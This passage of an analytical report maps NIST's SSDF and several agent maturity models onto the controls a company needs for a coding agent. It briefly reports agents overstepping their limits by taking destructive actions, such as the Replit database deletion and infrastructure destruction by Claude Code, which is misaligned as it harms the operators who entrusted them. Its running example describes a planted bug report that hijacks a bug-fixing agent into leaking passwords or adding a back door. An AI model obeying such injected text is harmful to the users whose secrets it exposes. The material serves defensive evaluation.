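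NIST's December 2025 draft of version 1.2 (Booth et al.) adds two practices to the main framework. PO.6 covers continuous improvement, and PS.4 covers reliable software updates, including gradual releases and a way to undo them. None of the draft's 49 tasks deals specifically with AI, and PO.5.3 remains only in the profile. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and still listed the document as an initial public draft in March, so a company that wants to adopt it should check for a final version.

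Anyone who maps a maturity model to SSDF should also say which document they used. PW.3 covers training data integrity in the AI profile, but in version 1.2 it is a retired number whose tasks NIST has moved elsewhere.

### The end of mandatory US attestation

The US government gave SSDF much of its commercial importance. In September 2022, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to have software producers state that their work followed certain SSDF practices. If a producer couldn't provide this statement, the agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). A standard form for the statements followed in March 2024.

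OMB withdrew the attestation requirement on 23 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint that the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that the government had already dropped a plan to write the attestation into federal purchasing rules.

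Agencies may still use the form, but they now decide for themselves what assurance they need, based on a risk assessment. They must also keep complete inventories of their software and hardware, according to Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Memoranda*. A company that sells an agent to two agencies may therefore get two different sets of questions, and either could go beyond SSDF.

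### NIST's unfinished overlays for agents

NIST is working on separate guidance for running AI systems. Its SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security controls, and an "overlay" selects and adapts those controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. ("Super intelligence" is again the US government's new term for AI.)

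The agent overlays could supply many of the operating controls that SSDF leaves out, but NIST hasn't published them. The project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, offers a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for only one of the five overlays. That outline covers predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify and don't act through tools. For now, a company that wants to connect SSDF to agents has to do so itself.

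### OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment

OWASP instead started with a model that already had levels, its Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), which rates how securely a company develops software. In August 2025, OWASP released the AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA), which adapts SAMM to AI.

Cyber Compliance Watch's *OWASP AIMA* lists eight domains. Five of them (Governance, Design, Implementation, Verification and Operations) are also the five main parts of SAMM. The other three are Responsible AI, Data Management and Privacy.

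Each domain has three levels, which run from ad hoc work to continuous improvement, and two streams. "Create & Promote" covers putting a practice in place, and "Measure & Improve" covers checking whether it works. Under Design, for example, a company might write a threat model for each AI system, then count how many later incidents the threat models had missed. The separation is useful because a company can easily adopt a practice without checking whether it works.

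The extra domains exist because developers don't write an AI model's behaviour line by line. OWASP SAMM's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2026) explains that the behaviour comes from training, so the security and integrity of the training data become much more important. That explanation fits a model better than an agent, because the bug-fixing agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and on what it reads while it works. A planted bug report can misdirect the agent even if its training data was clean.

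AIMA has no domain for agents, their identities or their tools. Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* lists the challenges as opaque models, poisoned data, adversarial attacks and uncertain regulation. AIMA came out four months before OWASP's list of agent risks. A company could still rate its agents under the existing domains, using Design for threat modelling and Operations for monitoring and incident response, but it would have to write its own questions about tokens and tool calls.

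AIMA covers more of a system's life cycle than NIST's AI profile does because it includes operations. It gives a software company maturity levels and some coverage of running systems, but the agent-specific controls have to come from another model.

### SSDF practices and the agent controls they cover

The matches below follow the wording of the tasks, since the examples are optional. "Full" means a company carrying out the practice would already have the agent control. "Partial" means it would have some of the control, or would need to interpret the practice generously to get it all. "Absent" means it could carry out the practice completely without having the control.

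| SSDF practice | Agent control | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| PO.2, roles | A named owner for each agent | Partial | The company defines roles for people in development, but doesn't have to list its agents |
| PO.5, environments | A protected place for a coding agent to work | Full | The company separates and protects every development environment, whoever or whatever works there |
| PS.1, access to code | Repository access limited to what the agent needs | Full | The task applies least privilege to tools and services as well as people |
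| PS.1, access to code | A separate identity and a short-lived credential | Partial | Individual accounts appear only in an example, and expiry doesn't appear |
| PS.3, provenance | An AI-BOM that lists the agent's model, tools and MCP servers | Partial | The company records the components of the software it releases, which may not include the agent that wrote it |
| PW.4, outside components | Only vetted packages in the finished software | Full | The company checks outside components throughout their lives |
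| PW.4, outside components | Only vetted MCP servers | Partial | A server that only the coding agent uses isn't a component of the software |
| PW.7, code review | A person reviews the code that agents write | Partial | Automated analysis alone can satisfy the task |
| RV, response | Fixing vulnerabilities in code that an agent wrote | Full | The origin of the code makes no difference |
| RV, response | Stopping a hijacked agent and revoking its access | Absent | The tasks deal with vulnerabilities in software, and a hijacked agent may not involve one |
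| None | Checks on each tool call | Absent | SSDF has no equivalent |
| None | Limits on an agent's autonomy | Absent | SSDF has no equivalent |

All four full matches concern code or the place where people and agents write it, while the missing controls cover the agent's actions and how to stop them.

Some of the partial matches are nearly complete. For example, NIST defines provenance broadly enough to include the people and processes that changed a component. A company's provenance records could therefore include which agent and model produced each change, much as the AI profile suggests recording the versions of build tools.

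The same MCP server can fall under PO.3 or PW.4, depending on how it is used. The bug-fixing agent's server is a development tool, so it fits PO.3, where NIST's examples include assessing each tool's security, verifying its integrity regularly and watching its logs for unusual behaviour. If the company sold a product containing an agent, the MCP software in it would be a component and PW.4 would apply. A company that assigns the two practices to different teams should settle which one checks the server.

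Checking packages before release doesn't stop the agent from running a malicious one during its tests. A repository of approved open-source packages, one of NIST's examples under PW.4, would help if the agent could install packages only from it.

The CSA AISMM's DEV category overlaps with more of this table than any other category in that model.

### Software producer or agent operator

SSDF is for companies that make or buy software, while most of the agent models rate how a company runs its agents. A company with a coding agent may be a software producer, the agent's operator and the agent vendor's customer at the same time. SSDF has tasks for the producer and a vocabulary for the customer to use with the vendor. It has almost nothing for the operator beyond PO.5, which protects the development environment where a coding agent works. PO.5 wouldn't cover an agent that answers customers'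 questions in a live system.

The demands apply to different jobs, so they don't contradict each other, but each party may expect the other to do the missing work. When one organisation hosts a service that another uses, Booth and colleagues recommend that the parties agree on who is responsible for each task and how each will show that it has done its tasks. The bug-fixing agent's vendor might agree to fix flaws in the agent and announce model changes, while the company would remain responsible for the token, the permissions and the choice of MCP servers.

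### Fixed releases and changing behaviour

Under PS.2 and PS.3, a producer gives customers a way to verify each release, such as a hash, and archives its files. Both practices can be applied to the code that the bug-fixing agent writes, because after release it is ordinary software.

NIST's framework fits the agent itself less well. If the provider changes the underlying model, the agent's own files still match their hash, but earlier test results no longer describe how it behaves. An edited prompt, a new tool or a planted instruction in the agent's memory could have the same effect.

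This is also mainly a difference in scope, because the company can keep its release controls and extend them. PS.1 includes configuration stored as code, so the company can protect the agent's prompts, tool list, permission rules and model version the same way it protects its source code. The AI profile recommends retesting a model after retraining or when it gets new data sources. The company could also retest when it introduces new tools or prompts.

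Memory is harder to control in this way, since it is supposed to change. The company could clear it after each task, but the agent would then lose whatever it had learned. Some providers may also not let customers stay on one model version. For AI models whose history a company can't fully track, the profile recommends documenting which parts the secure practices don't cover. An assessor can then at least see where the test results stop being reliable.

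Keeping a tool at a fixed version conflicts with updating it promptly, but this conflict exists within SSDF and the maturity models as much as between them. Companies that installed the new version of postmark-mcp gave an attacker copies of their email, while an old version of mcp-remote left its users open to an attack that the new version prevented. Neither always updating nor always waiting for a long review would have handled both cases.

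PS.4 suggests a compromise by recommending that producers release updates to a few systems first and keep a way to return to the previous version. A company could test updates to its agents' tools the same way, trying each one on a single agent with dummy data. With postmark-mcp, that test would have revealed the theft only if someone had checked the full list of recipients on a sent message.

### Practices with and without levels

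SSDF has no maturity levels, but its format is compatible with that of a maturity model because a company can use the model to decide what to do next and SSDF to decide how to do it. Mogull warns against treating the CSA AISMM as a checklist, and NIST gives the same warning about SSDF.

NIST connects its tasks to maturity models. The draft of version 1.2 includes the 2017 edition of SAMM and another model, BSIMM, in its references. For the task of reviewing or analyzing code, it cites SAMM activities at levels 1, 2 and 3. Two companies could therefore both perform the task, one by occasionally checking its riskiest code and the other by using analysis tools adapted to each application.

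Counting completed tasks would be a poor substitute for maturity levels. In the AI profile, Booth and colleagues give 21 of the 48 tasks a high priority, 22 a medium one and 5 a low one. A company could therefore complete 27 tasks, or 56% of the total, without doing any of the high-priority ones.

Staged scoring, in which one unmet goal keeps a company at a lower level, can conflict with NIST's advice to leave out practices that don't apply. If a staged model required companies to protect model weights at level 3, a company that used only hosted models could follow NIST's advice and be stuck at level 2. The CSA AISMM avoids this with its deployment labels. Other models could do the same, so the problem is the lack of exemptions rather than the use of levels.

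A smaller disagreement is over when continuous improvement should start. The Capability Maturity Model places it at level 5, whereas NIST's PO.6 is one of 21 practices and a company may adopt it at any time. NIST's position suits agents better. A company with a single agent and no monitoring can still learn from its first incident, and it would be odd to postpone that until level 4. But improvement at level 5 relies on measurements that take time to build, and PO.6 doesn't require them.

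### Roles written for people

SSDF assigns work to "personnel" and "qualified" people. It therefore doesn't fit neatly when one agent writes the code and another reviews it.

Under PW.7, code review means that a person looks at the code, and code analysis means that tools examine it, with or without a person. By these definitions, an AI reviewer performs code analysis. PW.7 lets a company choose review, analysis or both, so a company could satisfy it without anyone reading the code its agents wrote.

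Soldani's level 3 is stricter because it requires a named reviewer who is independent of the author. A company that meets this rule also meets PW.7, so the two don't conflict. But a company that follows SSDF may not have reached level 3.

The AI profile makes one similar change, to design review. The main framework lets a company have software designs reviewed by a qualified person who wasn't involved in the design, by automated processes, or by both. The profile requires both. It doesn't make the same change to code review, where it would matter more to a company whose agents write most of the code.

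PO.2 includes training for everyone whose work contributes to secure development, but an agent can't take a course. The nearest equivalent is to test the agent on the work before giving it the job, and again when its model changes. This isn't in SSDF, but it would serve the same purpose.

The demands contradict each other on multi-factor authentication. One of NIST's examples under PO.5 is to require it for all access to development computers and resources. It often depends on something a person does, such as confirming a login on a phone, which an agent working overnight can't do. A company that turned the example into a universal rule would have to either ban unattended agents or let them use a token that a person had obtained after logging in, as in the bug-fixing agent's arrangement.

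The company can resolve this with a separate rule for agents. People would use a second factor, while each agent would prove its identity with its own cryptographic key and receive only temporary access. NIST's examples also include a process for approving exceptions to security requirements and reviewing them periodically, which would prevent the agents' exception from becoming permanent by default.

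### Attestation or runtime evidence

An attestation is a producer's statement about how it develops software. Runtime evidence, such as a log of blocked tool calls, shows what an agent did on a particular occasion. The two can appear to conflict even when both are accurate. For example, the bug-fixing agent's vendor could truthfully attest to secure development even though the agent, running on a borrowed token, posted a customer's password.

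On Saleme's scale, an attestation would count as E1 evidence at most, because the evaluator would have examined only a document. It couldn't support a claim that the agent refuses to open password files. A successful test could support that claim, but it wouldn't show that the vendor fixes vulnerabilities promptly or protects its build system. A buyer should ask for both the attestation and the test results if they are available.

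SSDF also requires evidence beyond statements. Under PO.3, a company sets up its tools to produce "artifacts", which NIST defines as pieces of evidence, and under PO.4 it collects and protects the information it needs for security checks. Lipner, who runs the software security industry group SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that a company with a mature programme will almost certainly meet SSDF's requirements and produce artifacts along the way. His main objection to the federal attestation was that it covered only some of SSDF. Contrary to OMB's description, he didn't find it especially burdensome.

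This conflict matters less in practice now that the mandate has ended. When every agency had to collect the same statement, vendors had a strong reason to focus on being able to sign it. OMB now lets each agency decide what to ask for. An agency can ask a coding agent's vendor to test whether a planted bug report can make the agent reveal a dummy password, or it can ask for very little.

### The bug-fixing agent at a company that follows SSDF

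Suppose the company in the running example carries out every task in the draft of version 1.2 and has also adopted the AI profile. When the bug-fixing agent arrives, the company already has:

- development environments that are separate from production, with monitoring for suspicious behaviour and for passwords stored as plain text
- a repository that only authorised people, tools and services can reach
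- checks on outside packages before they become part of a release
- human review or automated analysis of all new code
- a record of the components in each release
- a process for receiving reports of vulnerabilities, fixing them and issuing updates.

It may still lack:

- a list of its agents, with an owner for each
- an account for the bug-fixing agent, with a credential that expires
- an inventory of the MCP servers that its coding agents use
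- rules on which tools the agent may call and with what inputs, and software that enforces them
- a decision on what the agent may do without a person
- a log that links each tool call to the prompt and the text behind it
- a tested way to stop the agent and cancel its token.

These practices would help considerably if an attacker used the planted bug report to add a back door. The change would have to pass review or analysis, and NIST's examples include having experts look for back doors. If the back door still reached customers, the company would have a process for finding other releases with the same flaw and sending out a fix. Borah's identity stages don't include any of these practices.

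They would help less if the report asked the agent to copy private material into a public description. Monitoring for plaintext secrets would probably have found the database password, and the company could have moved it somewhere safer. But the agent could still copy private source code, which it needs for its work. The description isn't code, so neither the review nor the package checks would apply to it. Monitoring might detect the leak, although the agent routinely reads code and posts descriptions.

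The borrowed token weakens the practices the company already has. Its repository may record every change against an individual account, as NIST suggests, but the agent's changes would appear under the developer's account. If the agent also signed them with her key, the signatures would verify correctly and investigators would identify the wrong author. The company should therefore start by giving the agent its own account, which would make the existing record-keeping accurate. It could then require a person or a fixed rule to check anything the agent posts outside the company.

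## How maturity models for agents have been tested

Researchers have tested maturity models for agents in simulations, through expert review and by rating real software. These tests can expose faults in a maturity model, but none of them compares incidents at real organisations on different levels. They therefore don't show whether a company that moves up a level, for example by giving its bug-fixing agent a separate account and logging its tool calls, will have fewer incidents.

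### Acharya's simulated enterprises

*Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) presents the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model (AAGMM), which has five levels and twelve governance domains. The model is based on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. It mainly addresses "agent sprawl", which takes five forms: agents that duplicate each other's work, shadow agents, orphaned agents, permissions that grow over time, and chains of delegation that nobody monitors.

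Acharya tested the model with 750 simulation runs across five enterprise scenarios and five maturity levels, an average of 30 runs per combination. Compared with simulated organisations at level 1, those at levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents, 94.3% less sprawl and a 32.6% higher rate of effective task completion. The differences between all levels were statistically significant.

These organisations are simulated, so someone had to decide beforehand how a level 4 company differs from a level 1 company. If the rules give a level 1 company 50 incidents a year and a level 5 company 2, the simulation will show a 96% reduction whether or not the rules are right. A statistically significant result doesn't validate the rules, because it only shows that the difference is too large to come from the simulation's random variation.

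### A simulation of hospitals

In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) propose a framework for hospitals called Unified Agent Lifecycle Management (UALM), with a four-level maturity model. They simulate three invented hospitals, with 150, 400 and 800 beds, under four conditions: no governance, only a registry of agents, a simplified version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and UALM. They publish enough of their assumptions for readers to trace how those assumptions produce the results.

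Each hospital went through 1,000 runs under each condition, or 12,000 in all, and each run covered six months. Random events occurred every month. For example, an agent had a 5% chance of losing its owner and a 4% base chance of facing a prompt injection attempt.

Only hospitals under UALM reached level 2, in 18.5% of runs for the small hospital, 19.5% for the medium one and 21.1% for the large one. A hospital has to meet seven thresholds at once to reach a level. The medium hospital's averages in month six show how close it came:

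| Measure | Level 2 requires | UALM | Simplified NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | At least 80% | 89.4% | 76.5% |
| Median time to revoke credentials | At most 14 days | 3.1 days | 15.5 days |
| Tool calls logged | At least 60% | 86.5% | 54.9% |
| Agents running without an owner or approval | At most 10% | 6.4% | 12.4% |
| Workflows limited to the minimum patient data | At least 60% | 71.7% | 40.5% |
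| Agents that have drifted from their approved set-up | At most 15% | 14.6% | 27.3% |
| Incidents per agent per month | At most 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The UALM average meets six thresholds but misses the one for incidents, which probably explains why most UALM runs stayed at level 1. Prakash and colleagues instead say that the time it takes to revoke credentials often keeps a hospital from reaching a higher level. That fits the results for the simplified NIST framework, where revocation takes a day and a half longer than the limit, but not those for UALM.

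### The assumptions behind the hospital results

The most important assumption is the share of harmful events each condition detects, which Prakash and colleagues set at 78–92% for UALM and 25–50% for the simplified NIST framework. They also assumed that UALM's controls would become more effective each month, from 50% of full strength in the first month to 97% in the sixth, and that the alternatives would follow lower curves.

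UALM's assumed effectiveness averages 78% over the six months. Multiplying the assumed detection rates by that average gives 61–72%, close to the simulation's results of 62–74%. The detection results therefore follow almost entirely from the assumptions.

Prakash and colleagues tested whether the results depended on their assumptions by changing how often events occurred and how fast the number of agents grew. UALM still reduced incidents by 56% in the worst case, compared with 60% in the standard one. But these changes affected every condition, so they could barely change the comparison. Prakash and colleagues did not vary the detection rates, which are the main reason UALM does better.

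Changing UALM's effectiveness mattered much more. When its adoption stalled at about 74%, the medium hospital had 0.186 incidents per agent per month instead of 0.111. Prakash and colleagues say stalled adoption erases about 80% of the benefit, but their figures imply about 45%. If 0.111 is a 60% reduction, the hospital would have had about 0.28 incidents per agent per month without governance, and stalled adoption would still prevent a third of those.

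The effect sizes need similar caution. The difference in time to revoke credentials has a Cohen's d of 6.06, which means the two averages are about six standard deviations apart. The averages differ by 12.4 days, so the standard deviation is only about 2 days. Real hospitals would probably vary much more. With a standard deviation of 10 days, the same difference would give a d of 1.2.

### Why a simulation can't show that levels reduce incidents

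A simulation's results follow from an assumed rule for how controls affect incidents, so they can't show whether that rule is true. Prakash and colleagues describe their results as projections and say that no real data on hospitals using UALM exists yet.

Their model also uses the incident rate as one of its seven criteria for a level, a problem that real data wouldn't solve. A hospital can't reach level 2 with more than 0.10 incidents per agent per month, or level 4 with more than 0.02, so hospitals at higher levels have fewer incidents by definition. To find out whether the other six measures protect patients, researchers would first have to calculate the level without the incident rate.

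The simulation casts some doubt on two of those measures. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the share of orphaned agents, and the share that had drifted from their approved set-up, could predict the next month's incidents in a hospital without governance. In the medium hospital both correlations were about 0.6. In the large one they were about −0.47, so a higher share tended to be followed by fewer incidents the next month. They suggest this is because incidents had levelled off while both shares kept rising.

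Simulations are still useful for finding problems in a design. This one showed that few hospitals would meet all seven thresholds within six months, even under favourable assumptions. It also showed a drawback of central control, since incidents rose to about 2.8 times their usual rate when the central system was down. And it suggests first measuring how many harmful events the controls detect in a real hospital.

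### Expert review of AI-ZTMM

Experts have judged whether the controls in AI-ZTMM, the zero-trust model by Mok and colleagues, make sense. They can do this without inventing incident rates. AI-ZTMM's four levels come from the Zero Trust Maturity Model of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and organisations assess themselves.

According to Naik and colleagues, experts reviewed AI-ZTMM, and its developers checked its coverage against case studies in MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. No organisation had yet applied it.

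A coverage check tests whether the model has a control for each attack in the collection. It can reveal a missing subject, such as MCP servers. But a control can cover an attack without being able to stop it. For example, a requirement to review outside packages would cover the postmark-mcp theft, even if the reviewer would have approved the harmful version. A coverage check also doesn't show which level would have been enough to stop the attack.

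If a maturity model's developers have already read the cases, they can add a control for each one and achieve full coverage. A harder test would use only attacks published after the model was finished, and would ask people who hadn't worked on it to decide which level, if any, would have prevented each attack.

Prakash and colleagues held informal conversations with hospital IT and security leaders, but only to check that UALM was practical. Naik and colleagues tested CLEAR, a method for evaluating agents that isn't a maturity model, against the judgements of 15 people who manage agent deployments. They report that its combined score had a correlation of 0.83 with those judgements, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. This is good evidence that CLEAR measures something those managers care about, but they were rating how ready the agents seemed, and they could all have missed the same weakness.

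### How AgentStripes rates a released agent

Naik and colleagues at the company Algen.AI tested *AgentStripes* more directly, by applying it to 30 real agents. The model's 40 capabilities include keeping runs within limits, protecting secrets and isolating the code an agent runs.

Each capability gets a rating of 0 (absent), 1 (basic), 2 (adequate) or 3 (strong). A separate grade records how the assessor knows this, and each grade has a credit:

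| Evidence level | Source | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The assessor couldn't check the capability | 0 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published set of tests that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| E5a | The assessor's own sandbox | 1.00 |
| E5b | Tests by someone independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 |

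These levels are unrelated to Saleme's, which use similar labels. They are also finer than the SANS evidence cap, which only separates documented practices from undocumented ones. The score for a capability is:

capability credit = (rating ÷ 3) × evidence credit

If the bug-fixing agent's documentation describes a strong sandbox, the credit is 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50. If an assessor instead finds an adequate sandbox in the code, the credit is 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. Because a strong control that is only described in documentation can earn slightly more than a weaker one that works, Naik and colleagues also report the ratings and the evidence separately.

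The overall score is a weighted average of the credits, on a scale from 0 to 100. Capabilities whose absence could cause serious harm have a weight of 3, and the others have 2 or 1. Every 12.5 points earn a stripe, up to seven, but three gates can hold the agent at a lower level:

| Gate | What the agent needs | Most stripes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Basics | A documented purpose, instructions that let someone else run it, clear tool descriptions and no exposed secrets, all rated at least 1 | 0 |
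| Safety | Limits on runs, reporting of failures, separation of untrusted input, control of consequential actions, protected secrets and isolated code, all rated at least 2 | 1 |
| Demonstration | The safety behaviours shown in the developer's runs (E3) | 2 |
| Demonstration | The same behaviours shown in rerunnable tests or the assessor's sandbox (E4 or E5a) | 4 |
| Demonstration | The same behaviours shown in independent tests (E5b) | 6 |

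A score of 45 is enough for the bug-fixing agent to earn three stripes, but the safety gate limits it to one if it runs its tests directly on the developer's computer. Once its vendor adds an adequate sandbox that is on by default, the agent moves up to two stripes. It can't go higher until someone shows the safety behaviours in actual runs.

To show that the agent separates untrusted input, a tester has to try at least twenty injected instructions that the developer hasn't seen, five times each, and none may trigger a consequential action. The planted bug report would be a suitable case. To show that the sandbox works, the tester has to have the agent run at least ten programs that try to read secrets, write outside the workspace or open a network connection, and the sandbox has to contain every attempt.

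The borrowed token would hardly affect the result. *AgentStripes* has no capability for managing an agent's identity, and in the version that Naik and colleagues tested, least privilege counts only when it raises the score. They plan to correct how least privilege is scored in the next version.

### Results for 30 repositories

Naik and colleagues chose 30 popular public repositories of Python agents. They didn't run any of the agents, so the evidence could not exceed E2 and no agent could earn more than two stripes. Automated tools searched the files for facts such as exposed keys. Three language-model judges then rated each capability based on a selection of the files, and fixed rules turned their ratings into a level.

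Of the 30 repositories, 18 received a definite level, with 17 at one stripe and 1 at two. The other 12 were undecided, 9 of them between zero and one stripe and 3 between one and two. The safety gate was the limiting factor for 20 repositories. The most common weaknesses were running code without isolation (16 repositories) and poor control of consequential actions (15).

The undecided results are weak evidence about the agents. The judges saw a median of 11 files per repository, out of a median of more than 130, and had instructions to abstain if a capability might be in a file they hadn't seen. Naik and colleagues examined every missing rating that affected a gate and found each time that the material was in the release but not among the files the judges received.

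Some of the definite results also depend on whether safeguards that are off by default are counted. Six of the seven development frameworks in the sample failed the safety gate, three of them only because a safeguard was off by default, such as human approval in LangGraph. A company that always turns approval on might reasonably consider LangGraph safer than its rating, but the lower rating is appropriate for a company that installs it unchanged.

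The gates influenced the levels far more than the scoring did. When Naik and colleagues randomly varied the weights, the evidence credits and the width of a stripe 2,000 times, at most one repository changed level in any trial. Lowering the safety gate's requirement from a rating of 2 to 1 changed the levels of 13 of the 30 repositories. Naik and colleagues set that requirement by their own judgement, without outside experts, and haven't tested it against actual harm.

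They also revised the rules after seeing the results. Under the previous rules, the same ratings put 26 repositories at one stripe and 4 at two, with no undecided category. The new treatment of missing evidence is more honest, but a fair test of the revised model needs agents that were not used to revise it.

### Rejudging the same repositories

If two assessors give the same agent different levels, the level can't be a reliable guide to its safety. Naik and colleagues measured agreement between assessors, and report finding no published measure of it for any of the other maturity, readiness or governance models for agents they examined.

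When a new panel of judges received the same evidence for all 30 repositories, 27 repositories kept their level. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.79. A separate comparison of 22 repositories also used new judges, but most of the repositories had a different selection of files as well. Only 11 kept their level, and kappa was 0.09, which is close to chance.

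The method is therefore fairly consistent when the evidence stays the same, but the choice of files can affect the result as much as the judging does. An assessor who picks files that show an agent's safeguards could arrive at a different level from one who picks at random, even if both follow the rating rules. Naik and colleagues conclude that judges need either all the files that affect the gates or the ability to ask for more.

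Consistent ratings can still be wrong. All the judges came from one family of language models, so they may make the same mistakes, and no human rated the agents for comparison. The software confirmed that 99% of the judges' quotations appeared in the cited files, but nobody has yet checked whether the quotations supported the ratings.

Agreement was also poor on the separation of untrusted input, the capability most relevant to the planted bug report. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was 0.37, well below the 0.667 that Naik and colleagues require. Even an adequate rating shows only that the agent passes outside text to the model as data, and the model may still follow instructions in it.

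Naik and colleagues state that the levels are not validated. They plan to test whether agents with higher scores fail less often when tools and networks break, and whether agents held back by the safety gate violate more rules under attack. Those results would show whether the levels predict behaviour in tests, but not whether they predict incidents in companies.

### Reconstructing real incidents

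Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, tests a narrower kind of maturity: whether a company can use its records to answer a specific question about an agent's decision. He uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that it can because a log exists. For example, a complete log could show that the bug-fixing agent opened the password file but not who had authorised it to read passwords.

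The method checks the evidence for each part of a decision, including who acted, on whose authority, under which policy and on what data. Its five levels range from ad hoc records to continuous checks that the evidence is sufficient.

Solozobov tried the method on 140 invented scenarios and three public incidents: the Replit database deletion, a destructive command run by Cursor in August 2025, and the destruction of a training site's infrastructure by Claude Code in February 2026. In all three incidents, the public record shows what the agent did, but no single document shows under what rules anyone had authorised it.

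The reconstructions ranged from 53.6% to 100% complete. Solozobov says this range describes how his software behaves and isn't external validation. The exercise shows that a maturity model can be applied to real incidents. Because it examines them after they happened, it doesn't establish whether a company with better records would have been less likely to have one.

### Whether the models measure the right controls

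Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue in *The CASE Framework* that existing models, including Acharya's, record whether governance activities exist and how widely a company has adopted them, but not whether they are the right activities for the problem. Better simulations or more consistent assessors wouldn't fix this, since a company could still score well for thoroughly doing something that doesn't work.

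They divide the problem into four scales, each with its own established field of study:

| Scale | Field | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Control theory | The agent drifts from its task |
| Several interacting agents | Complex adaptive systems | One agent's error spreads to others |
| People supervising agents | Cybernetics | People approve more than they can understand |
| A large fleet | Reliability engineering | Performance declines without anyone noticing |

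Human review is their clearest case. Telukunta and colleagues rely on the Law of Requisite Variety, which holds that a controller needs at least as many different responses as the system has ways of going wrong. They turn it into a condition:

human capacity × gain from supporting tools ≥ variety of the agents' behaviour at its peak

A company may have a review policy, trained reviewers and a record of every approval, and still fail this condition. A maturity model that checks only whether a review process exists would have missed the fall in human review that He and colleagues found. However, the condition is hard to measure, because a company would need a sensible way to count the varieties of an agent's behaviour.

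The objection applies well to policies, committees and training, which appear in most of the models. It applies less well to *AgentStripes*, whose upper levels require tests of whether the controls work, or to the hospital model, which measures results such as the time to revoke credentials. Telukunta and colleagues cite only a few maturity models, so their claim that none addresses the deeper question is too broad.

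They report that 82% of documented agent failures crossed more than one of their framework's four layers, and that none of 22 tools fully covered the layer for interacting agents. Sorting failures into these layers shows that the framework can describe them, but not that following it would prevent them.

They also propose a five-level model in which the weakest layer counts most. All 35 public deployments they scored fell in its lowest band. This may accurately reflect current practice, or the public record may leave out controls that companies keep private. Either way, the scores can't yet show whether deployments at higher levels do better, because none scored above the lowest band.

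### The missing link between levels and incidents

In March 2026, the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo said that no study had compared many organisations over time. None linking maturity levels to incidents appears to have come out since. Naik and colleagues ran 600 literature searches in October 2026, and the organisational models they describe are based on self-assessments, surveys, interviews or simulations. Their search focused on the evaluation of agents and wasn't exhaustive, so a small or unpublished study may exist.

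Few studies even place real organisations on a maturity scale. Naik and colleagues list an interview study that placed 12 companies on a six-level scale, and a comparison of two companies' practices for language-model applications. Anderson's model for codebases comes from a single project.

A useful study would have to be much larger. If, for example, 20% of level 1 companies and 10% of level 3 companies had a serious agent incident each year, researchers would need about 200 companies at each level for an 80% chance of detecting that difference over one year. The level 3 companies would also need to have really reached that level.

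The comparison would have to allow for other differences between the companies. Those with mature programmes may run more agents, so researchers should count incidents per agent and compare agents with similar powers. Some companies improve their controls because they have just had an incident, so an assessor should record each company's maturity level before the incident count begins. Better monitoring could also make the safer companies look worse, as may have happened in Gravitee's survey.

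Researchers could avoid the monitoring problem by giving every company the same test. With permission, they could send a harmless planted bug report to coding agents at companies at different levels and record how many agents opened a dummy password file and how long each company took to notice. This would cover only one kind of attack, but it wouldn't depend on companies finding and reporting their own failures. If agents at level 3 companies opened the file as often as those at level 1, the higher level would offer no extra protection against the first stage of that attack.
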